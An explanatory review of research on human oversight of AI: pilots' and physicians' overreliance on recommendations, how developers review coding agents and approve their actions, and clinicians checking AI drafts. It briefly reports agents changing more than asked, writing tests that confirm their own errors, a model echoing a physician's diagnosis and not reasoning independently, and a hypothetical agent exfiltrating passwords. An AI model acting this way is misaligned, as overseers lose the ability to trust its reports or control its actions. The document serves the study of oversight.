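In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The AI recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it did not account for traffic, and many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, so they counted choosing Hanover without thinking about traffic as overreliance.

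| Version of the tool | Pilots who overrelied |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Two pilots in the recommendations group did think about traffic, and both had ignored the suggested airports and come up with their own options. This supports the argument for forward reasoning, although those pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

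The numbers are too small to show that hints are safer than recommendations. Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for that sixfold increase runs from 0.9 to 39. The pilots without AI overrelied least, so process-oriented support may have reduced the harm done by recommendations but been no better than a clear table. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest benefit was the quick overview of information, which the version without AI also provided.

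Hints can mislead too, because what a tool highlights can influence which airport people choose even if it never recommends one. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots without the highlights treated the wet runways as unimportant. Many who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they also thought the runways were safe.

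Recommendations did not save time compared with hints. After an engine failure, pilots with any version of the AI decided about 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than pilots without it. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.073). Six of the eight pilots who had both used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already favoured. Pilots with recommendations alone more often had to start by checking the suggested airport.

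Preparation helped less when circumstances changed. The engine failure kept pilots busy for several minutes while the aircraft moved on, so they had to reorient themselves. Many had prepared for an urgent landing, but when Hamburg closed they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

The pilots' questions also suggest that they mainly needed to know what the tool's figures and evaluations covered. Seventeen pilots asked about this, for example whether the flying time included the approach to the runway. Only three asked why the tool had recommended a particular airport.

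### Feedback on a plan the person already has

Another way to support forward reasoning is to ask people for their own plan first. In a study Zhang and Reicherts worked on, people chose investment funds for an investor with a given profile. One tool, RecommendAI, suggested funds with short explanations. The other, ExtendAI, asked participants to describe their intended trades and reasons, then added feedback on what they might have overlooked.

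With ExtendAI, participants had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. They also found the feedback easier to understand because it referred to their own reasons. With RecommendAI, they tended to review each suggestion separately and were less aware of how it affected the whole portfolio.

But participants were evenly split over which tool they preferred. RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and clearer actions, while ExtendAI required them to write out their thinking, which can be hard work. Feedback can also come too late, when people have settled on a plan and don't want to change it. Zhang and Reicherts think the best time for feedback is when someone has a rough idea but is still weighing its pros and cons.

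Miller (2023) makes a more radical proposal in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, using the example of two imaginary friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller described them during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

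Miller argues that most AI tools recommend an answer and, if the user disagrees, give more reasons for it but little help in assessing any other. He proposes "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option and doesn't necessarily recommend one. For example, a doctor who suspects melanoma could ask what evidence supports or contradicts that diagnosis, then ask the same about a harmless mole. The tool might also rule out very unlikely conditions to keep the list manageable.

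His argument rests on research into how people explain surprising events. They think of possible causes, look for evidence that makes each more or less likely, and revise the list as they learn more. A recommendation can interrupt this process by focusing them on one possibility. Evidence about several options should help them keep comparing.

This proposal is untested, and the show of hands is weak support for it because people who prefer Prudence in a lecture hall may prefer Bluster when they are busy. Miller cites an experiment in which participants least liked the interventions that made them think harder, such as having to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Those interventions slightly reduced overreliance, but task performance did not differ significantly.

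The approach also depends on which evidence the tool selects. If it omits the most important fact against melanoma, the doctor may think she has weighed both sides when she has not. People can also give too much weight to accurate information, as they did with the red runway warnings.

### Comparing a prediction with one's own judgement

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the development of such a tool for 18 months. It estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital tried it with nine infants. To protect the infants' care, the developers showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the clinicians could always compare it with their own judgement.

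The developers expected the clinicians to want a technical account of how the model worked, but when asked, the clinicians couldn't say what they needed. So the developers showed them only the prediction and waited for questions. The first infant had a predicted risk of 1%, and the clinicians agreed and asked for nothing more. The second infant's predicted risk was also 1%, but the clinicians had seen some slightly worrying signs, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

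The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement about another infant. One clinician replayed a ten-second passage several times, pointing at the movements, until her colleagues saw the signs too. This gave the developers the idea of graphing the predicted risk for each five-second part of the video, so that clinicians could replay the parts with high predicted risk and judge the movements for themselves.

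For the third infant, the AI predicted a total risk of 8%, and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part of the video and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. The eighth infant was harder to judge because the AI predicted a 76% risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One said, "My first thought is: what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did an extra assessment of the infant's movements. The infant did not do very well on it. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but decided to watch the child more closely.

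Sporsem and colleagues use the term "evaluative requirements" for what a system must show users and let them do so that they can test their own judgement against its output. The graph meets such a requirement without explaining how the model works. The lung radiologists who zoomed in on a circled nodule were making a similar comparison.

However, comparing judgements takes extra time, which may disappoint managers who bought the tool to save time. The comparison can also make clinicians think they understand the model when they don't. When they find a clenched fist in a high-risk part of the video, they may assume that the model responded to the fist, although it could have responded to something else. They may then treat the tool almost as a colleague who thinks as they do, and check it less.

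The study shows what made the clinicians willing to use the predictions, but not whether the graph made their decisions more accurate. Clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only when a child is one or two years old, so nobody could tell at the time who was right about the eighth infant. Two of the study's authors also belonged to the project, and one of them may make money if the system is sold.

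### How single pieces of information change a decision

An AI advice screen may show a risk score, a list of unusual symptoms and a suggested treatment, each with a different effect. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) call these pieces reasoning cues, and in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* they studied eight kinds in the treatment of sepsis. They first observed six intensive-care teams. Then 25 physicians thought aloud as they each worked through four complex cases based on real patients, three with different AI displays and one without AI. The displays drew on the records of similar past patients.

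The researchers identified eleven ways in which cues influenced the physicians. Sometimes mentioning a treatment was enough to influence them. For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, in some way. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw these displays considered giving them, and nine eventually did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them.

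Other cues led physicians to look more closely. One display showed that a patient had a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but the disease did not appear on her latest scan. Four of the five physicians who saw this cue looked for other evidence, decided that the problem had resolved and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. They treated her more boldly than the six physicians without AI, none of whom gave her more than a litre.

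Some physicians abandoned a plan after learning that few others had chosen it. One was about to stop fluids and give diuretics, then saw that "pretty much nobody did that" and reconsidered. Comparing plans this way may prevent an unusual mistake, but it may also discourage a good decision, because common practice is not always best.

Physicians rejected many suggestions, but rejecting them could also be useful. When a display suggested withholding both fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, one physician explained why the patient needed the drugs and, in doing so, identified a possible kidney complication. By contrast, a list of the ways a patient resembled others had no observed influence on anyone, and physicians paid more attention to what was unusual.

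The interviews suggest that cues are most useful for matters of judgement, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw a treatment. Physicians wanted little help with decisions that hospital rules already settle, such as giving antibiotics promptly when they suspect sepsis. Several wanted to form their own impression first, and some disliked seeing options that were unrealistic for the patient.

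But a cue that changes a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. The cases had no agreed right answers, so Sivaraman and colleagues could not say whether the nine physicians who gave diuretics were right. Physicians also made only five or six decisions per case with each display, so the findings are better evidence of how information affects a physician's reasoning than of how often it does.

### Whether the AI or the physician goes first

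If people reason better when they form their own opinion first, the AI should answer second. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnosis with the physician's, point out where the two differed and comment on both.

Physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first answered with ordinary resources such as medical databases and web searches, gave their answers to the AI and could then revise them. Graders who did not know where the answers came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

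| How the answers were produced | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better with AI than physicians did with ordinary resources. The difference in overall score between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. It also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds versus 688), but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

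The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that physicians score higher when they answer first. It also didn't measure overreliance, because physicians could score well just by copying the AI's answers. A fairer test of checking would include enough cases in which the AI was wrong.

The 75% figure for the AI-second group comes from its first answers, so the comparison is between the same physicians before and after they consulted the AI. Some of the gain could therefore come from having a second look at the case. After physicians consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, about 8% of the total.

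Having physicians answer first had an unexpected drawback. The AI often failed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, even though the researchers had told it to. In a comparison of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three diagnoses the physician had reached alone in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers, but in only 3% when it went first.

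A physician who types in a wrong diagnosis and asks the AI for a second opinion may get agreement that only looks independent. A simple remedy would be to have the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's diagnosis, and show its result only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis.

### When the AI is better than the person

The physicians in both groups scored no higher than the AI alone. This raises the most serious objection to withholding recommendations, which is that people may miss an answer better than their own.

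Suppose an AI tool gives the right diagnosis in 90 of 100 cases and a physician working alone gets 75 right. A physician who accepts every recommendation gets 90 right. If the tool shows only evidence, without a recommendation, the physician has to get more than 15 additional cases right to beat 90. If the physician sees the recommendations and corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones, but also overrules 5 of the 90 right ones, the total falls to 89. The check is still worthwhile if the four corrected errors were dangerous and the five new ones were minor.

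Hiding the recommendation makes most sense when the person has important information that the tool lacks, as the pilots did about traffic. It makes less sense when the tool is reliably better and the person has nothing to add. Miller partly accepts this objection, and intends evaluative AI for decisions that have serious consequences, are infrequent and leave time to explore the options. A radiologist who spends less than three minutes on each patient could hardly use a tool to explore several possibilities every time.

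People hand long tasks to agents to avoid doing the work themselves, so repeating all 100 steps of a task to check it would cancel most of the benefit. They can still do a small part independently. For example, an analyst might write down a rough estimate of annual sales before opening the agent's report. If the estimate is about €4 million and the report gives €9 million, the analyst has a reason to look further. An analyst who reads the report first may instead find reasons why €9 million is plausible.

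## How software developers oversee coding agents

Software developers were the first professionals to use agents on a large scale, and they have better ways to check an agent's work than most professionals do. They can compare each changed line with the old one, run the program, and undo a change that fails. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and described four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work afterward.

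A developer at an online shop might ask an agent to let customers cancel an order within 30 minutes of placing it. The agent edits files in the repository, which stores the project's code and its history. The changes then go into a pull request, a proposal that someone usually reviews before the developer merges it into the shared code.

### Control and planning before the agent starts

Developers control agents in advance through settings and standing instructions. The shop's developer might keep a file in the repository with instructions for the agent to use the existing payment code, and a list of commands it must never run, such as those that delete customer records. One interviewee called the instruction file "the most important asset" and kept improving it. Others used the default settings, and one had no say because another team had set up the agent.

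The model may not follow a written instruction, so an instruction is weaker than a block that the surrounding software enforces. Several interviewees felt they had little control over what an agent did, regardless of its instructions.

In co-planning, the developer and the agent plan the task together before the agent writes code. For the cancellation feature, the agent might propose adding a button, checking the time, refunding the customer and returning the goods to stock. The developer might then ask what should happen if the warehouse has already packed the order. Some interviewees wrote the most important piece of code themselves and gave it to the agent as a guide. They also divided large tasks into small parts that they could test separately.

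Developers gave agents detailed requests because an agent that has to fill a gap in a request may fill it differently in different places. One developer said the result was a "hodgepodge of a project". But developers couldn't always tell how much detail an agent needed, and explaining a task can take longer than doing it.

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and saw the same preference for small steps. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across all 13 was 1.8 steps per prompt.

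### Why developers rarely watched the agent work

Most of Dhanorkar's interviewees never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small. If an agent needs only a minute to add a cancel button, for example, the developer can wait and look at the result.

Usage data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) fit this explanation. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Watching could save the most time on these long turns, but few people would read a log for that long.

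Interviewees also had little success correcting an agent partway through a run. One said that new instructions didn't get the agent back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Developers looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, instead of following every action.

Other developers report more monitoring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They kept 203 responses after discarding about two thirds of the submissions as careless, fake or otherwise unusable. Of these respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Agents had become more capable since the interviews, which may have given developers more to watch. But some respondents may have counted leaving the agent's window open while they did something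 else, such as answering email, as watching.

The most common reasons developers in the survey gave for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command.

### Why each repair means another review

When the agent finishes, the developer usually opens a diff, which shows the lines the agent added and removed. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees approved every line because colleagues would ask him exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes built only for demonstrations. Existing products needed more care because a change in one place could break something elsewhere.

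Interviewees felt that they had to review all the code again after every repair, because a repair could introduce a new error elsewhere. For example, a developer at an online shop might read the diff and see that the refund leaves out the delivery charge. The agent corrects this, but also rewrites a function that the checkout page uses to calculate delivery, so the checkout may now be wrong.

The time a developer spends on review can grow quickly. If each version has a probability a of being acceptable, the developer will need an average of 1/a reviews. At 20 minutes per review, the average total is 40 minutes if half the versions are acceptable and 80 minutes if a quarter are. This assumes that later repairs are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones and that the developer rereads everything each time.

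Developers can save time by storing the version they have reviewed and looking only at what changed afterwards. If the agent then rewrites a delivery function, for example, the new diff would show that change but not the lines of the checkout page that depend on the function, because the agent didn't touch them. To catch a problem there, the developer would have to know about the connection or have a test that covers it.

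Reading the code is also slow because the developer didn't write it. One interviewee wanted to make a very small change, such as adjusting a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the agent's code was organised.

In the survey, 63% of developers said they compared the agent's code with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% focused on understanding the approach. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%) or another developer (21%). More than half struggled with large changes across several files, and about as many found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

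### Four shortcuts and how they fail

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used to cope with this volume. The researchers regard these as practical adaptations, not laziness. Interviews can't measure how often the shortcuts let errors through, but we can see how each could fail.

Many developers treated the plan as an accurate account of the agent's work. A plan is much shorter than the code, and they had often helped to write it. But the finished code can differ from the plan. For example, a plan for cancelling orders might include returning goods to stock, while the code refunds the customer and leaves the stock count unchanged. This risk is realistic, since one of Dhanorkar's interviewees said that an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent.

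Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. For the cancellation feature, one test might try to cancel an order after 10 minutes and another after 40. Both could pass even if the program let a customer cancel an order that had already left the warehouse. The problem is worse when the agent writes the tests too. If it wrongly assumes that refunds exclude delivery, it may write code that refunds too little and a test that checks for the same wrong amount.

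One interviewee argued that developers could stop reading the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the product's designers wanted. But someone would then have to judge whether the tests were complete, which can be as hard as reading the code because a missing test is easy to overlook.

Another shortcut was to skim the agent's output, explanations or summary of changes. One developer read only the first line of each function, which gives its name and inputs, and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. This is a quick way to find unwanted functions, but it would not reveal that the agent had written `minutes > 30` instead of `minutes <= 30`, because that mistake is inside the function. Another developer asked the agent to draw a diagram of large pull requests to see whether the main parts were connected. The diagram could miss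 the same kind of mistake, and it might itself be wrong because it is also AI output.

Developers trusted agents in areas they themselves didn't know well. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Even after reading every line, someone new to a language may not recognise code that is unsafe or that fails only under heavy use.

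Some developers gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. How much this helps depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent is wrong on 10 of 100 tasks. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on about 81 tasks and both wrong on about one, so at most about 1% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. But if both agents give the same wrong answer on six tasks and their other errors fall on different tasks, they will agree on 86 right answers and 6 wrong ones. About 6.5% of the agreed answers will then be wrong, which is not much better than the 10% for one agent alone.

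### Checking code outside one's own field

Huang's observations suggest another way to work in unfamiliar areas. Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made. Huang and colleagues describe all nine as working in their own field, but elsewhere list one of them as working outside it. Three others, all on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they paid close attention to the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour. Two refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and the third used a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs.

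A developer who can't judge Go code can still test what the program does. To check a 30-minute limit on cancelling orders, for example, they can place an order, wait 31 minutes and try to cancel it. This data-oriented check can reveal a fault that a beginner would miss in the code, but it covers only the cases the developer thinks to try, and a security hole may never show up in ordinary use.

Huang and colleagues conclude that experienced developers don't practice "vibe coding", in which people trust the AI and don't carefully review its code. They observed 13 developers and surveyed another 99. Those surveyed said they changed the agent's code about half the time on average, and none considered agents suitable for working entirely on their own. But the 13 observed developers knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful, and most of the evidence about the other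 99 is their own description of their habits. Neither part of the study measured how many errors people found.

### Reviewing code and approving actions

An agent may ask for permission while it works, for example to run a command, install a package or open a file containing passwords. Allowing or refusing such a request is called action approval, and careful code review can't replace it.

Suppose the shop's agent asks to clear a database to test cancellations with fresh orders. If the developer approves and the database is the live one, the shop loses its real orders. The diff would still show only the new cancel button and refund code, and every line could be correct. The agent could also read a password file and send its contents to an outside service without changing the code.

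Reviewing code and approving an agent's actions require different kinds of thinking. A code reviewer examines something that already exists, can return to it later, and can usually reject it before it does any harm. A developer approving an action has to predict what a command will do, often while working on something else. That can require knowing which database the agent is connected to, for example, and skill at reading code may not help with that.

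Wu and colleagues asked the same developers about reviewing the agent's code and approving its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other 97, the figure was 67%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the survey was too small to rule out a moderate real difference.

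The 61% figure counts every developer who often approved at least one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. Approving a routine web search without studying it is often reasonable. For individual types, the share of all respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 36% for using the internet or connected services to 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, which is still high for requests that could expose a company's passwords.

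Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. 70% of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also tire of reviewing more approval requests, which could explain the gap. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, but they didn't measure how many requests each person received.

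Developers who inspected diffs were more careful with four of the seven types, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff helps by giving people something concrete to examine before they approve. For other actions, an agent could show which files or records a command would affect. In the shop example, a message that the command would delete 48,000 live orders would be much harder to overlook than the command itself.

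### What happens as approval requests pile up

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans. A plan describes the task in terms the developer understands, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. The high approval rate of permission requests doesn't prove that users are careless, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

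Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, without telling testers what the experiment measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that people can approve a dangerous command without noticing the danger, but the rate at work may differ. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if something went wrong. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to support replacing these requests with an automatic check by an AI model. Since 14 August 2026,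 that check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

Many users had already stopped approving every action. In earlier usage data, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

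Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user was present. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Someone who notices that an agent has stalled may still miss a dangerous command that takes half a second. People who kept using the product for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

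Many developers would prefer something between approving every action and checking only at the end. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, almost all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. For the cancellation feature, a milestone might come when the agent has finished the refund code but hasn't yet connected it to the payment system. Thirteen of the 21 worried about subtle bugs getting through review.

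Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that uses a developer's past decisions to predict when to ask for approval. If the developer often refuses changes to one file, the agent asks more often about that file, and if they keep approving changes to another, it asks less. But developers may approve changes out of habit rather than trust. In one test, Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the user wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, so by that standard many of them would appear to want fewer check-ins even if they weren't reading the requests. Hedwig also considers how carefully a developer reviews changes and lets developers set firm limits, but Shukla and colleagues tested it only with artificial histories of a cautious and a permissive user.

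### How much time checking takes

Early studies measured how long people spent checking much smaller pieces of AI output. Wu and colleagues cite research by Mozannar and others in which programmers using Copilot, then mainly an autocomplete tool, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

The research organisation METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to notes on the trial by the programmer Simon Willison, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output.

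The developers thought AI had made them faster. In a later report on AI use, METR (2026) says they overestimated its effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. Developers' estimates of how long they spend checking AI output may be just as unreliable.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new participants, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Participants who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Running several agents makes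 it harder to measure the time spent checking too, since a developer may review one agent's work while waiting for another.

Even when individual developers save time, their colleagues may have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. Ten months later, the average developer was producing about twice as many pull requests. The total had more than tripled because more people were also contributing, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many to review.

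| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Automatic reviews filled much of the gap. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Approval without comment leaves no sign that anyone read the code, though someone may have. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. He et al. think this is because work piled up while reviewers' capacity stayed limited.

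The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But it would undo a change only after someone noticed a fault, and developers often fix faults in other ways. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites less reassuring figures from the analytics firm Faros AI, which cover 22,000 developers at a much larger group of companies. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output. Neither dataset comes from a randomised experiment, so it is unclear how much of the increase in bugs and incidents resulted from AI-written code and how much from weaker review.

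## Checking clinical and legal documents against their sources

Doctors and lawyers have to check an AI draft against its sources because they can't test it by running it, as a developer can with code. Without this check, a lawyer may learn that a brief is wrong only when an opponent attacks it. For a discharge letter, the sources are the patient's record, drug references and treatment guidelines. For a legal document, they are the contract, the statutes and the earlier court decisions it relies on.

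### Splitting a document into claims

Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, argue that advice to "double-check" AI output is too vague to teach. A single paragraph can contain an accurate definition, an outdated recommendation and an invented citation, so they want medical students to judge each claim separately. Otherwise, a student who confirms one statement may assume that the statements around it are right too. Their method has five steps:

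1. Split the text into claims. If one part of a sentence could be true while another is false, the sentence contains more than one claim. Details such as the dose and the type of patient stay attached to the claim they belong to.
2. Decide what to check each claim against. The student may need to ask whether the claim is true, whether the cited source supports it, whether it is current and applies locally, and whether it suits this patient.
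3. Set the effort. A claim needs more evidence when it concerns a particular study or patient, when the guidance changes often, or when a mistake could cause harm.
4. Inspect the evidence itself, not the AI's paraphrase of it, and judge how far it supports the claim.
5. Record the decision and the reasons for it. The student can use the claim only as background for learning, revise it, decide not to rely on it, or refer it to someone such as a supervisor or pharmacist.

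Imagine that an AI tool drafts this sentence for a discharge summary: "Mrs Lind, 84, developed an irregular heartbeat after her hip operation, began a blood thinner at 5 mg twice daily, needs no lower dose because her kidneys are healthy, and should take the drug for life." It contains at least four claims:

| Claim | Source to check | What the doctor finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The irregular heartbeat began after the operation | Heart tracings from before and after | Normal before surgery, irregular two days later | Keep |
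| She began the drug at 5 mg twice daily | Medication chart | The chart shows this dose | Keep |
| She needs no lower dose | Drug reference, blood tests, age and weight | Her kidneys are healthy, but the reference halves the dose for patients over 80 who weigh less than 60 kg, and she weighs 54 kg | Ask a pharmacist or senior doctor before she goes home |
| She should take the drug for life | Cardiologist's note | The cardiologist planned to review the drug after three months | Revise |

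Colson and Ballard wrote the framework for learners and included no category for simply accepting a claim, so the table adds "keep" for claims the record supports.

The dose shows why the choice of source matters. The medication chart proves that Mrs Lind received 5 mg, but not that 5 mg was right for her. A doctor who checked only the chart and the kidney tests would find no error and still send her home on twice the proper dose. The dose also needs more careful checking than the date her heartbeat changed, because a wrong dose could cause serious bleeding.

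Nobody has shown that the framework helps people catch more errors. Colson and Ballard describe it as an educational model, not a validated assessment tool, and call for studies that compare it with ordinary advice to check AI output. They warn that the full procedure may be impractical in urgent care and could overload beginners. The evidence that students need help is stronger. Colson and Ballard cite a study in which final-year medical students correctly judged a median of 56% of AI responses when they also had to justify their answers, and another in which trainee general practitioners identified constructed hallucinations with an average accuracy of 55%.

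Judging each claim separately can also be a mistake, because errors in the same output may share a cause. For *The Verification Gap*, Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues (2026) asked 373 medical students and professionals in Pakistan what they would do after finding one invented reference in an AI-written text. Of these, 54% said they would delete that reference and keep using the rest, while 27% said they would check everything else first. Checking the rest is safer, because a tool that has invented one reference may well have invented others.

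### How much clinicians say they check

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large Romanian hospital. Fifty-six used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT and mainly for referral and discharge letters. These regular users said they checked, on average, 70% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record, and 64% had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if nobody had corrected it.

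The 64% is the share of users who had ever seen such an error, not the share of drafts that contained one. The 70% is an average of people's own estimates and doesn't show which drafts they skipped. One doctor might sensibly skim a routine appointment letter and read every line of a discharge summary, while another might skip whatever arrives at the end of a long shift. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't distinguish selective checking from complacency.

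Users who had encountered a clinically relevant error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had not. Encountering an error may have made them more careful, but people who check more also have more chances to find errors.

Answers vary greatly with the setting and the question. In Sajjad and colleagues' survey on academic and research work, 59% said they usually didn't check AI output before using it, and only 1.3% said they checked nearly everything. The researchers recruited participants through social media, so these figures may not represent medical staff in Pakistan. People may also take more care with a letter about a patient than with a literature search.

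### What physicians caught when researchers planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) observed the checking itself. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
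- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one corrected all four. Yet 15 of the 20 believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. Counting edits is therefore a poor measure of how well people check, since a physician may soften the greeting and add a phone number without questioning the medical advice.

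Two studies of AI-drafted replies in real clinics also cannot show how many errors reached patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the electronic logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low use in other pilots, where clinicians had to edit nearly every draft they used. Low use might mean that clinicians recognised bad drafts, or only that they preferred their own wording.

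The 70% from the Romanian survey and the detection rates of 35% or less from Biro's experiment don't contradict each other, because survey respondents reported how many drafts they checked, while the experiment measured how many errors people caught. If 100 letters each contain an error, and staff read 70 of them line by line and catch 35% of the errors in those, they catch about 25 errors. Reading all 100 letters with the same skill would raise that to 35, but doubling the detection rate to 70% would raise it to 49, even if staff still read only 70 letters.

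Biro's experiment involved only four errors and 20 physicians, too few to establish a general detection rate. It was also a simulation, and the physicians may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk.

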